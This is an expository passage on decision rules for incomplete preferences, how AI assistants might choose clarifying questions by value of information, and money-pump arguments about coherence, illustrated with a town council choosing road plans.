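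When there is no compromise plan like B, choosing at random between options can help. One of Troffaes's examples has six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. The most cautious bet pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the second with probability 20 per cent and the third with probability 80 per cent gives an expected payoff of 2.4 on either heads or tails, which is more than the cautious bet pays.

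### Staying put

Under Bewley's inertia rule, an agent leaves its current option only for one it prefers, so its choice depends on where it starts. It also doesn't settle on an option if it prefers another available one. A council committed to C moves to B, and one committed to E moves to A. A council already committed to A stays there because it doesn't prefer B or D to A.

Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. On his account, people are rational if they do the best they can, using reason and the information they have, to further their interests and values. A council that stays with A meets this standard because none of its settled preferences favours another plan, but it would meet the standard equally well if it switched to B. Bewley recommends inertia partly because it spares people from constantly revising their plans,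 and partly because it protects them from money pumps.

The rule depends on what counts as the agent's current position, and Bewley offers three accounts of this. In the simplest, a new option comes as a complete surprise, and the agent's position is whatever it had already planned to do. In the second, the agent foresees new options but can tell them apart from old ones, and its plan uses a new option only if doing so improves the plan according to every probability in the set. Bewley proves that at least one plan of this kind is unbeaten by any other plan if the new choices are suitably independent of everything else. In the loosest account, the agent can't plan for every contingency, so it makes rough plans and abandons them only for an improvement.

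That last version can leave someone worse off, as Bewley shows with a borrower who will later earn either 3 or 5. The borrower thinks the chance of the low income is somewhere between 1/6 and 1/3, and there is a small chance that insurance against it will come on the market. If they ignore this possibility, borrowing 2 now is a reasonable plan. When the insurance does appear, buying it is not clearly an improvement, so by inertia they don't buy it. But if they had borrowed slightly more at the start and planned to buy a little insurance if they could, they would have done better at every probability in the range. Bewley concludes that it isn't rational to ignore the insurance, however unlikely it is. The only defence of the loose version is that nobody can think of everything. Bewley adds that powerful computers would not help, because the limit is imagination.

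The main objection to inertia is that it gives history so much influence. Two councils with the same preferences can end up with different plans because one started at C and the other at E. The rule also barely helps if the town has built nothing yet. Every plan is better than building nothing, so the council may move to any of the maximal ones.

### Limiting the damage

The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose lowest possible score is highest. The council would then choose B, which scores 6 at any weight, while A and D could each score 2.

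Maximin compares options only by their worst cases, even when those differ very little. Suppose an engineer proposes a plan that scores 5.9 for time and 9.5 for quiet. Under maximin the council still chooses B, because the new plan would be worth 5.9 if only time mattered. The council gives up as much as 3.5 points to avoid a possible loss of 0.1, even though the new plan is better unless w is above about 0.97. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* makes the same criticism with a case in which the cautious choice can gain at most 0.1. Mogensen and Thorstad object more generally that maximin ignores how a policy does under moderate assumptions.

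Narrowing the range of weights can only remove plans from the maximal or E-admissible sets, as Troffaes points out. But it can make maximin select a plan that it previously rejected. If the council learns that w is at least 0.8, A is worth at least 7.6 and maximin switches to A. A system that uses maximin therefore shouldn't delete a plan just because the rule once rejected it.

*Minimax regret* chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest. It also selects B, whose greatest regret is 3, compared with 7 for both A and D. A plan's regret is greatest at one end of the range, because each plan's score is a straight line when plotted against w and the top score never bends downwards. This rule does depend on what the council could have had, so it would select the plan scoring 5.9 and 9.5 over B.

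The weakness of minimizing the greatest regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the choice between two others. If only B and K are available, B's greatest regret is 1 and K's is 2.5, so the council builds B. If A is also available, B could fall 3 points short of A, while K could fall at most 2.5 points short of the best plan, so the rule selects K. K is also worse than a coin toss between A and B.

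### Setting a threshold

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, by the economist Herbert Simon, proposes a rule that demands less of the chooser. An "aspiration level" separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, and the agent looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. This approach, now known as *satisficing*, can save a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. The next sixteen moves could have gone about 10^24 ways, but he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

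If the council sets a floor of 5 for both time and quiet, it can accept either B or C, even though B is a point better on both. Simon anticipates the objection with the example of a house seller who counts any price over $15,000 as satisfactory but would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One reply is that offers often come one at a time, so the seller may never have both to choose from. Another is that the extra money may matter little once the price is high enough. Neither reply helps a council that can choose between B and C now and cares about the extra point.

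We can fix this by removing every plan that loses to another reachable plan and then applying the floor. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest something similar for a related rule. They treat the threshold as a necessary condition and use other grounds, such as ruling out dominated options, to choose among the options that pass. If one plan beats another on both counts, the order doesn't matter, because the better plan passes any floor that the worse one passes.

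The order can matter once the council has narrowed w. Suppose w is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the only choices are C and a plan that scores 4.9 for time and 9 for quiet. The second plan is better throughout that range but falls below the floor of 5 for time. If 5 is a legal minimum, the council has to build C. If someone chose 5 as a convenient round number, the council should choose the second plan despite the floor.

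A floor may also rule out every option or leave several. No plan in the town scores 7 on both counts, and a floor of 2 on both leaves A, B, D and K after the repair. Simon's procedure doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory action exists, or that there is only one.

### Being good enough in most cases

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes *robust satisficing* as asking what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Supporters of the method recommend it for *deep uncertainty*, where the evidence is too poor to assign reliable probabilities to the possibilities.

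Planners have applied related methods to long-term policy. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. The researchers looked for policies with low regret across 1,611 combinations of assumptions, rather than settling on one forecast. They found that the combined policy could do better than the tax alone if consumers differed in their preferences and either the technologies became cheaper at scale or people learned from using them.

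Suppose the town's council counts a combined score of 5.5 as good enough. B meets this threshold at every weight, A only when w is at least 0.5, and D only when w is at most 0.5, so the rule selects B. If the council raises the threshold to 7, B no longer meets it at any weight, while A and D each meet it over about 29 per cent of the range.

Comparing shares of the range looks a lot like assigning probabilities. If every value of w were equally likely, A's share would be its chance of being good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad find the same assumption in one of the method's precursors, Starr's domain criterion, which selects the option that is best for the most probability assignments and explicitly gives all of them equal weight.

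The assumption also affects the answer. Suppose w lies between 0.2 and 0.8, B is unavailable, and 5.5 is still good enough. A and D then each pass in half of the range. But the council could express the same judgments as the number of points of quiet that one point of time is worth, which is w/(1 − w) and runs from 0.25 to 4. A passes whenever this number is at least 1, which is 80 per cent of the range. If the council instead expressed the value of quiet in points of time, D would pass in 80 per cent of the range. A plan that passes everywhere, as B did, avoids this problem.

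Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply. Shares of a set are probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is the right one, and many philosophers deny that a set of probability functions contains a right one. On their view, the set as a whole is the appropriate response to poor evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is, especially since practitioners often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct value to know. They also think it fails when the uncertainty is directly about what will happen, because exactly one future will come about.

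The same distinction seems to apply to the town's weights. If the gap is tentative and the council has some w that it hasn't worked out, comparing shares amounts to guessing how likely each value of w is. If the gap is assertive, there is no correct w to guess, and the shares are more like a count of votes.

Yakov Ben-Haim's version, called info-gap theory, measures robustness without assigning probabilities. An option's robustness is how far the best estimate could be wrong before the result stops being good enough. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which this measure is equivalent to the probability of success. When these conditions hold, an agent that chooses the most robust option also maximises its chance of a good enough result, even if it doesn't know the probabilities.

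Suppose the council must choose among A, D and K, its best estimate of w is 0.5, and a score of 4.5 is good enough. A passes if w is at least 0.36, D if w is at most 0.64, and K if w is at least 0.29, so K tolerates the largest error in the estimate. K is also at least as likely to pass as A, whatever the probabilities are, because it passes whenever A does. But if there is a 60 per cent chance that w is below 0.28, D has at least a 60 per cent chance of passing and K has at most a 40 per cent chance. Robustness and the chance of success agree for A and K, which both fail when w is too low, but they can disagree for plans that fail in opposite directions.

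The two aims differ in principle but often coincide in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to argue that an agent should count the cases in which an option is good enough rather than those in which it is best. Counting the cases in which an option is best is like holding an election where each voter names one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. In the town, A and D are each best over 3/7 of the range, and B over only 1/7. If someone adds a variant of A that scores 9.2 for time and 1.4 for quiet, A's share shrinks to 18 per cent and the variant gets 25 per cent. D then wins, although nothing about D has changed.

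Counting the cases in which an option is good enough is like approval voting, where voters may support every candidate they find acceptable. With a threshold of 5.5, B wins both before and after the variant appears. This stability disappears if the threshold is so high that each voter approves only of a favourite. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against defining "good enough" by low regret, although planners often do so.

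### What each rule adds to the council's preferences

All these rules go beyond what the council has said, some much further than others. Maximality adds almost nothing, while E-admissibility adds the requirement that an option be the top choice on some acceptable view.

Maximin and minimax regret need time and quiet to be on a common scale. Suppose the engineers report quiet out of 100 instead of 10, so that A is at (9, 20), B at (6, 60) and D at (2, 90). Because w can still take any value from 0 to 1, the council's preferences between plans don't change, and A, B and D remain the E-admissible plans. But while both rules selected B before, maximin now selects A, whose lowest score is 9, and minimax regret selects D, whose greatest regret is 7. To use either rule, someone has to decide that a point of quiet is comparable with a point of time, and that decision would settle much of what the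 council had left open.

A separate floor for each score avoids this problem, because the floor changes units along with the scores, but someone must still judge where to set each floor. A floor of 9 for time and 2 for quiet selects A, and the reverse selects a plan like D at (2, 9). Setting the floors at any maximal plan's own scores selects that plan and no other. Whoever sets the floors can therefore get any maximal plan they like, and so can whoever decides what counts as the status quo. Relying on inertia requires a reason to think that the current position deserves its advantage, for example because the council chose it or residents have built their lives around it.

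### Acting for someone else

These additions matter more when an AI system chooses for other people, since they are judgments that the people affected may not share. If the council has time to decide, the system can use maximality to remove the plans that lose to another plan and present the rest. It should be more careful about removing K or C for losing to a lottery, unless the council is willing to use one.

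When the system has to act alone, inertia works well for maintaining something people already rely on, such as a bus timetable. It is much less suitable if the system created the current position itself or if doing nothing causes harm. A system that started building E last week would treat A as its only permitted move, even though nobody had decided against B or D.

Maximin makes sense when different weights stand for different people and the scores measure comparable losses. If w = 1 represents drivers and w = 0 represents residents of the main street, B guarantees each group a score of 6. But maximin ignores group size, so a few households would count as much as thousands of drivers. Minimax regret is useful when the system will have to answer complaints, because it limits how much any group can say it lost compared with its favourite plan. Both rules depend on a scale that someone other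 than the system has approved.

Satisficing works well when the law or the council has already set minimum standards, or when there are too many options to compare. Robust satisficing extends this approach to long-lived projects with a clear target, such as a flood wall that must hold. A lottery may be the fairest answer when two groups have equal claims and there is no decent compromise.

In the town example, maximin, minimax regret, satisficing with a floor of 5 and robust satisficing with a threshold of 5.5 all lead to B. Their agreement is weaker support for B than it looks, because all four rules tend to favour plans that do moderately well on both criteria. If the council's true weight is 0.9, A is worth 8.3 and B is still worth 6. A system that recommends B should therefore tell the council which scale or threshold it assumed, so that the councillors can correct it before work begins.

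## Deciding what to ask and when to stop

If the council's true weight is 0.9, a system that recommends B loses 2.3 points that a single question could have saved. But questions take people's time, and many answers would not change the recommendation. Decision theorists have had a way to weigh this tradeoff since the early 1960s. The *value of information* of a question is how much its answer improves the choice on average, and a question is worth asking if that improvement outweighs the time it takes.

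### What an answer is worth

To calculate this value, the system needs to know how likely each answer is. Suppose every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A and D then score 5.5 on average and B scores 6, so a system that acts now builds B. If it could first learn w exactly, it would build D when w is below 3/7, A when w is above 4/7, and B in between. A and D each average 7.5 over the ranges where they score highest, so the expected score is 6/7 × 7.5 + 1/7 × 6, or about 7.29. Questions about w are therefore worth at most the difference between 7.29 and 6, about 1.29 points.

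Asking whether the council prefers A to D provides nearly all of this value, because the answer shows whether w is above one half. If it is, w averages 0.75 and A scores 7.25; otherwise, D scores 7.25. The question is therefore worth 1.25 points.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the general rule as

value of q = Σ_y p(y) · max_a E[u(a) | y] − max_a E[u(a)],

where y runs over the possible answers to question q, and a over the available actions. The first part is the average result if the system hears the answer and then takes the best action in light of it. The second part is the result of the best action without asking. The same calculation gives a value for every comparison in the town.

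| Comparison | Order changes at w = | Expected score after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or D | 1/2 | 7.25 |
| A or B, C or D, C or E, D or E | 4/7 | 7.21 |
| A or C, B or D | 3/7 | 7.21 |
| B or E | 5/7 | 6.93 |
| B or C, A or E | never | 6 |

The council has no reason to build C or E, so the system doesn't need to know which is better for its own sake. But asking about them is worth 1.21 points, the same as asking about A and B, because both pairs change order at w = 4/7. The question about C and E may be easier to answer if they resemble streets the councillors already know.

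Once the council says it prefers A to D, the only remaining doubt is whether w lies between 1/2 and 4/7, where B is slightly better than A. A second question, comparing A and B, would settle this but is worth less than 0.04 points. If each question burdens the council by the equivalent of 0.1 points, the system should ask only the first question.

If w lies between 0.45 and 0.55, no question about it has any value, because B is best whatever the answer. Between these cases, the value depends on how the system spreads its probabilities. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65, even learning it exactly is worth only about 0.14 points. A set of weights doesn't include these probabilities, so a system that calculates the value of information has to assume probabilities that the council hasn't given.

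The system also has to measure the burden of a question in the same units as the plans' scores. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) treats each question as being as bad as one wrong guess. If a person has n preferences and the system asks k questions and then guesses B of the preferences wrongly, the person's utility is n − k − B. If the preferences are yes-or-no and independent, the system's best guess about each is wrong at most half the time. Asking then prevents at most half a wrong guess on average but lowers utility by as much as a whole one, so the system should never ask. A question is worth asking only if its answer also reveals something about other preferences, as the answer about C and E does. Another approach is to let people set the burden themselves, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to work within the effort that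 each user is willing to spend.

### Questions that reduce the greatest regret

A system can avoid assuming probabilities if it judges questions by how much they reduce the greatest regret, which is the most its choice could fall short of the best option. In the town, B's greatest regret is 3. Asking the council whether it prefers A or D cuts the greatest regret to 0.5 whatever the answer, because the system can switch to the preferred option, which falls at most 0.5 short at the remaining weights.

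Regan and Boutilier used this idea to choose questions about policies in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first appeared in 2009). In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each combination of state and action earns a reward. The system starts with a lowest and a highest possible value for each reward. It then asks whether a reward is at least as high as the midpoint of its range, and either answer halves the range. People can answer by comparing a sure outcome with a gamble, so they don't have to give a number.

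The hard part is choosing which reward to ask about. Under the "current solution" rule, the system finds the policy whose maximum regret is smallest and the rival policy that could beat it by the most. It multiplies the width of each reward's range of possible values by how often each of the two policies earns that reward, then asks about the reward with the largest product. A simpler rule is to ask about the reward with the widest range.

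Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and so 50 rewards. With the current solution rule, the system needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy and prove it optimal. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. When it finished, the reward ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. With the simpler rule, the system narrowed them to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly.

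The saving was larger in a problem with 900 rewards, which involved dividing computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions. Regan and Boutilier report that these questions concerned about 107 different rewards on average, or 12 per cent of the total. When the system instead planned by maximin and chose its questions accordingly, the questions covered 68 per cent of the rewards.

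The current solution rule can still ask questions that don't help. Suppose all the ranges are equally wide in the choice between the council's two regional applications. The system then asks first about the bridge repair, the only event certain under both, even though the repair's value can't affect the choice.

### Questions about the difference between two policies

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by asking about the difference between policies. In their example, a robot gathers food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It has only four moves and walls block its way, so only two routes could be best. Both routes collect a cherry and neither reaches a pear, so the robot needs ratings for only two of the four foods on the map, the apple and the corn, to choose its route.

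In general, the method has four steps.

1. Draw several reward functions at random from the system's current beliefs, and find a good policy for each. These policies are the candidates.
2. Choose the two candidates whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
4. Update the beliefs and repeat.

If f and g again list how often each event occurs under the two policies, the difference is r · (f − g). When the beliefs about r follow a bell curve, the second step selects the pair with the largest variance in this difference, and the third selects the question that would leave the smallest variance. The bridge repair does not affect the difference because its entry in f − g is zero.

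A very uncertain difference between two policies may not matter to the choice between them. If one policy is ahead by 2 to 8 points, it is better wherever the true difference falls in that range. The first step reduces this problem because every candidate is the best policy for some reward function that the system considers plausible.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. With a swimming robot, the average regret after 20 questions was 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen to reveal as much as possible about the whole reward function. With a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Questions about the whole reward function therefore did no better than random ones. The new method produced much better policies, although the reward functions it learned were not necessarily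 more accurate overall.

The method took about 40 hours on the corridor tasks, while the alternatives took two or three. On a set of standard movement tasks, it did better on average than random questioning but worse on a few of them. In a simple driving task, it did only slightly better than seeking information about the whole reward. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward model learned this way may not suit other environments. For example, a robot that never asked about pears because a wall blocked them would need to ask about them if someone removed the wall.

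### Comparing the leader with its rivals

A much simpler rule can work when the list of options is short. In ALEC, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's version, the person judges how many times better one option is than another, and the system updates its ranking after every answer. It then asks the person to compare the current leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. Once the person has compared the leader with every other option, the system moves on to the second-ranked option.

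An analogy with electrical circuits justifies comparing the leader directly with a rival. If we treat each comparison as a one-unit resistor, the variance of the estimated gap between two options is proportional to the resistance between them. If only a chain of three comparisons connects the leader to a rival, the resistance is 3. A direct comparison adds a second path and lowers it to 3/4. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that no other single question lowers it as much. Their proof doesn't show which gap the system should measure next, so starting with the leader's closest rivals is a rule of thumb.

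The system stops when it is confident enough that the leader is nearly as good as the best option. Its bound is

chance that the loss exceeds ε ≤ Σ_j F(−(g_j + δ) / (s√R_j)).

Each term in the sum is the chance that one of the leader's rivals is better than the leader by more than the tolerance. For each rival j, g_j is the leader's estimated lead on a logarithmic scale and R_j is the resistance between the two. The tolerance on the same scale is δ = −ln(1 − ε), s is the estimated size of the person's errors, and F gives probabilities from Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Adding the terms may count some possibilities twice, so the total can overstate the risk but not understate it. The bound also accounts for earlier answers determining later questions.

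Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate the rule with a published set of judgments about how much people drink of seven beverages. Six judgments are enough to connect all seven, and water then ranks first. If no loss is tolerated, the chance of a wrong choice is at most 35 per cent. Comparing water with tea lowers that bound to 14 per cent, and then comparing water with beer lowers it to 5 per cent. A system that accepts a 10 per cent risk can stop there, after 8 of the 21 possible judgments.

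In simulations with 15 options, the system found the best option almost as often with 45 comparisons as with all 105 possible comparisons.

| Errors in the person's judgments | Best option found with 45 comparisons | Best option found with all 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Medium | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| Large | 65.2% | 67.5% |

Only the 2.3-point difference in the last row is too large to attribute to chance. When people make large errors, the extra comparisons help average them out, even if some involve options that nobody would choose.

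The bound is only as reliable as the system's assumptions about those errors. When errors were large and the system assumed an error size half the recommended one, losses exceeded the tolerance in about 17 per cent of the runs that stopped early, above the intended 10 per cent. The system also stops after a fixed number of questions, even if it has not reached the required confidence. With the recommended settings, this happened in 30 to 72 per cent of runs. A user therefore needs to know why the system stopped, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend reporting the reason along with the result.

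### Assistants that ask in words

Language models can put questions in ordinary words and interpret free-form answers, but they still need a way to choose what to ask. Many systems choose the question with the highest *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer reduces entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty as −Σ p log₂ p over the possibilities, so a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers yields one bit. Expected information gain doesn't depend on what the system will do with the answer. Asking whether the council prefers A to D yields one bit whether w could be anywhere from 0 to 1 or only between 0.45 and 0.55, but the answer is worth 1.25 points in the first case and nothing in the second.

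In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), a language model lists ten features that might matter in a domain, and a separate calculation selects informative comparisons between options with those features. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to more kinds of question, such as which of two considerations matters more, or whether a firm rule applies. Its system stores 200 guesses about what an investor wants. Each guess implies a ranking of the available portfolios, and the system looks for the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the ranking.

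Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five types of simulated investor, with 75 portfolios to choose from. After one question, its average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for the 2024 method. After five questions, it was 0.038, more than 90 per cent below the older method's. Much of this lead came from the information the system had at the start. A version that could ask only for comparisons between pairs began at 0.279 when it had the same survey data on real investors and the same initial stage for finding out which considerations matter. Without either, the regret after one question was above 0.44.

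For some investors, GUIDE's regret rose again after the early questions. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a late question that looks informative can still worsen an estimate that was already good. GUIDE is also designed to rank all 75 portfolios, although the investor needs only one. The test for relevance is meant to save this kind of effort, but learning how an investor ranks two poor portfolios may reveal something about how they rank the good ones.

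Other systems aim to learn more about the person. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to reconstruct a film viewer's whole profile in up to ten questions. They removed facts from complete profiles one at a time and taught the model to ask for the missing fact. Training raised the textual similarity between the reconstructed and original profiles from 0.40 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. A full profile is useful if the system will recommend films for years, but someone who wants a film for tonight may not need to be asked about directors. *VISTA* (2026) takes a middle course, choosing survey questions by how much they are expected to reveal about a person's answers to a set of target questions rather than about the person's values in general.

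*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares information gain with the value of information. Its assistant generates several interpretations of what the user might mean, simulates the answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On 2,000 ambiguous queries, a version that maximised information gain and one that asked until it was sufficiently certain were both about as accurate as this assistant. With the model GPT-5.4-mini, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

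In a second test, an assistant planned cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as avoiding dairy milk. With no examples of other users to learn from, the value-based assistant satisfied about half of these preferences. An assistant that always asked did about as well but asked eleven times as many questions. With examples, the value-based assistant satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask questions.

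An assistant may not need to ask first if the user can easily correct it. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users reply to a wrong answer with a correction, only the value-based assistant reduced the total number of questions and corrections. A town council can use one sentence to correct a draft report that recommends B, but a finished road is harder to correct. More reasoning did not produce the same judgment about when to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few questions and its accuracy did not improve consistently.

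### When to stop

Methods for choosing questions suggest different stopping points. Suppose all weights from 0 to 1 were equally likely, and the council has now said it prefers A to D. The thresholds in the table are only examples.

| Stop when | Current figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No question is worth more than its cost of 0.1 points | The best question is worth 0.04 | Stop and build A |
| The greatest regret is at most 0.1 | 0.5 | Ask again |
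| The chance of losing more than 5 per cent is at most 10 per cent | 5.7 per cent | Stop and build A |
| The ranking of all five plans is nearly certain | 1.38 bits of entropy | Ask again |

The first rule seems most sensible when someone can put a price on asking a question and the probabilities are reasonable. Limiting the greatest regret makes more sense when the probabilities are guesswork or the council could not accept the worst case. Being certain of the ranking is useful only if someone will use it.

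Many assistants instead stop asking when they reach a fixed level of confidence, but the right level depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. The penalty for each question was the same in both. The value-based system asked more questions about diseases because more points depended on a correct diagnosis. Across this game and two others, it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included confidence thresholds tuned separately for each condition.

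Value-based systems can also stop too soon, because most of them consider one question at a time. Suppose the town could close its main street to traffic. The closure would be worth 10 points if both shopkeepers and bus passengers accept it and nothing otherwise, and each group is equally likely to accept or refuse. The alternative, B, is worth 6. A system that looks one question ahead will ask neither group, because even if one accepts, the closure is worth only 5 on average and the council should still build B. But asking both groups raises the expected score from 6 to 7, because a quarter of the time both accept.

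In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 workshop paper, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) discuss this problem for an agent that loses some of its total reward each time it observes a reward. One more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that judges observations one at a time stops observing too early. They propose estimating how many observations it would take to change which option the agent prefers, then comparing the total reward lost by making them with the expected loss from committing now. They also point out that some observations are never worth making. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing that position's value can't help a player choose a move.

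### When the answers mislead

The example so far assumes that the council always answers correctly. Suppose instead that its answer about A and D is right only 80 per cent of the time. When the answer is wrong, the system builds a plan worth 3.75 on average, so its expected score is 0.8 × 7.25 + 0.2 × 3.75, or 6.55. Asking is then worth 0.55 points instead of 1.25. If the answer is right less than about 64 per cent of the time, the system should ignore it and build B. A system that trusts a random answer scores 5.5 on average, which is worse than not asking.

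*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proves that a robot with ambiguous instructions should ask exactly when asking prevents more loss than it causes, provided that the robot's probabilities are correct. Language models' probabilities aren't always correct. In one version of the guessing game, the value-based system of Dong and colleagues scored 5.01 when the penalty for each question was 0.05 points, and the best alternative scored 3.65. But when the penalty was 0.2 points, the value-based system scored −0.96, while a system that never asked would have scored 0. The value-based system probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

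Language models simulated the users in the tests of both GUIDE and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their simulated users' judgments of whether an answer was acceptable matched people's in 72 of 89 cases. That is encouraging, but real users may also get bored, misread a question or change their minds.

The way a question is asked can influence the answer. Fewer people favoured the full clean-up of the polluted beach when they named prices than when they chose directly. Similarly, the councillors might choose A over D and then name a rate of exchange between time and quiet that puts w below one half. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek note that their simulations leave out fatigue, the order of the questions, and anchoring, where an earlier figure influences later judgments. A system that adapts its questions could make such errors worse. For instance, once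 the council says it prefers A to D, the system may never ask about D again. When a single answer decides the matter, it seems worth asking the same thing in another form. If the two answers lead to different plans, the system should show the council both. Otherwise it can ignore any discrepancy.

### Gaps that no question can close

Calculating the value of a question assumes that the question has an answer. The figure of 1.25 points for asking about A and D is an average over possible values of w, one of which is assumed to be the council's. If the gap is assertive, and the councillors hold that time and quiet have no fixed exchange rate, the formula still gives 1.25. A system that relied on it would keep asking a question the council had already considered and could not answer.

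Treating hesitation as a tie makes this worse. Regan and Boutilier suggest that if someone says "I'm not sure" when asked whether a reward is at least some amount, the system can record the reward as close to that amount. Suppose the system asks whether w is at least one half, the council says it isn't sure, and the system records w as between 0.45 and 0.55. B is then best at every remaining weight, so the system stops asking. It has treated the council's inability to weigh time against quiet as a precise view that they matter about equally. Montazeralghaem and colleagues have their simulated user answer "No Preference" whenever the profile contains no answer. That reply could likewise mean either that the person is indifferent or that they have never thought about the subject.

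A system can allow for this by including "neither" among the possible answers and estimating how likely it is. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the council has no answer about A and D, and the system would build B in that case, the question is worth 0.6 × 1.25, or 0.75 points. That may still justify asking once. If the council does answer "neither", the system should lower its estimate of the value of related questions, because a council that can't trade time against quiet for A and D will probably have the same difficulty with C and E.

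At that point the system can stop trying to measure a preference and ask the council to decide between A, B and D, showing the score of each. If the council chooses A, that settles what to build. But the system should not record the choice as proof that w is above 4/7, because the council could have chosen D without making a mistake, and may do so next time.

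## Checking that a series of choices does not end badly

A council can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off, even if each choice is permissible. Suppose it has approved A, and a contractor offers to build D instead. The council doesn't prefer either plan to the other, so it may accept. The contractor then offers E in place of D. The council has no preference between those two either, so it may accept again. It now has E, which is a point worse than A on both time and quiet, and it could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

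Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces this money pump to a 1997 essay by Chang. In pumps that exploit circular preferences, a shortsighted agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, so it wants every trade around the circle and is bound to lose. The council's preferences allow both swaps but don't require either. It could keep D, and the contractor would then have swapped one plan for another and gained nothing.

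### Whether permission is already a defect

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that nobody could make a living by making such offers, but still criticizes preferences that allow the loss. The argument has five steps.

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because the council knowingly ends up with E when it could have kept A for free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices must be, unless the agent's preferences or beliefs are themselves at fault.
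3. The second swap was not irrational. A had already gone, and the council did not prefer D to E.
4. The first swap must therefore have been irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent happens to do later. Swapping A for D was therefore irrational even if the council would have kept D.

The resulting rule of precaution is that an agent should not give up an option for a later choice that could leave it with something worse than that option but nothing better. This rule blocks the two-swap pump, but Gustafsson also uses it to construct a pump that does force the agent to lose.

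To set it up in the town, we add plan F, at (7, 0), which scores one point lower than E on each measure, and plan H, at (1, 8), which scores one point lower than D on each. The council holds A and knows that the contractor will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as the council accepts one. The reasoning starts from the last offer.

| Offer | Plan offered | What refusing leads to | What precaution requires |
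|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | H | Keeping A | Nothing, since A and H are unranked |
| 3 | D | A or H | Accept, since H is worse than D and A is no better |
| 2 | F | D | Nothing, since D and F are unranked |
| 1 | E | F or D | Accept, since F is worse than E and D is no better |

The council must therefore accept E at once, although it would still have A if it refused all four offers.

For Gustafsson, it doesn't matter whether such a contractor exists, because rational preferences should not lead to a loss in any possible situation. The argument applies only to gaps that remain after the options are compared, which Sen calls assertive. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, much as a calculator can add two numbers without storing the sum in advance. If the councillors would rank A and D once they thought about it, they have no gap in this sense.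 But a system that hasn't asked the council about w could still make the same two swaps.

### Refusing to settle for less

Thornley's essay is about what money pumps imply for AI. Many writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent will waste resources unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences have such a function if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, Independence and continuity, but not that an agent loses anything by having preferences that violate any of these conditions. Showing that requires a money-pump argument, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails. Gustafsson's full case for the other three conditions also relies on completeness, although the case against circular preferences does not.

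One reader of the essay objected that every theorem has assumptions, so a result can need assumptions and still be a theorem. This seems fair as a point about the word "theorem", but it doesn't show that gaps in an agent's preferences lead to a loss.

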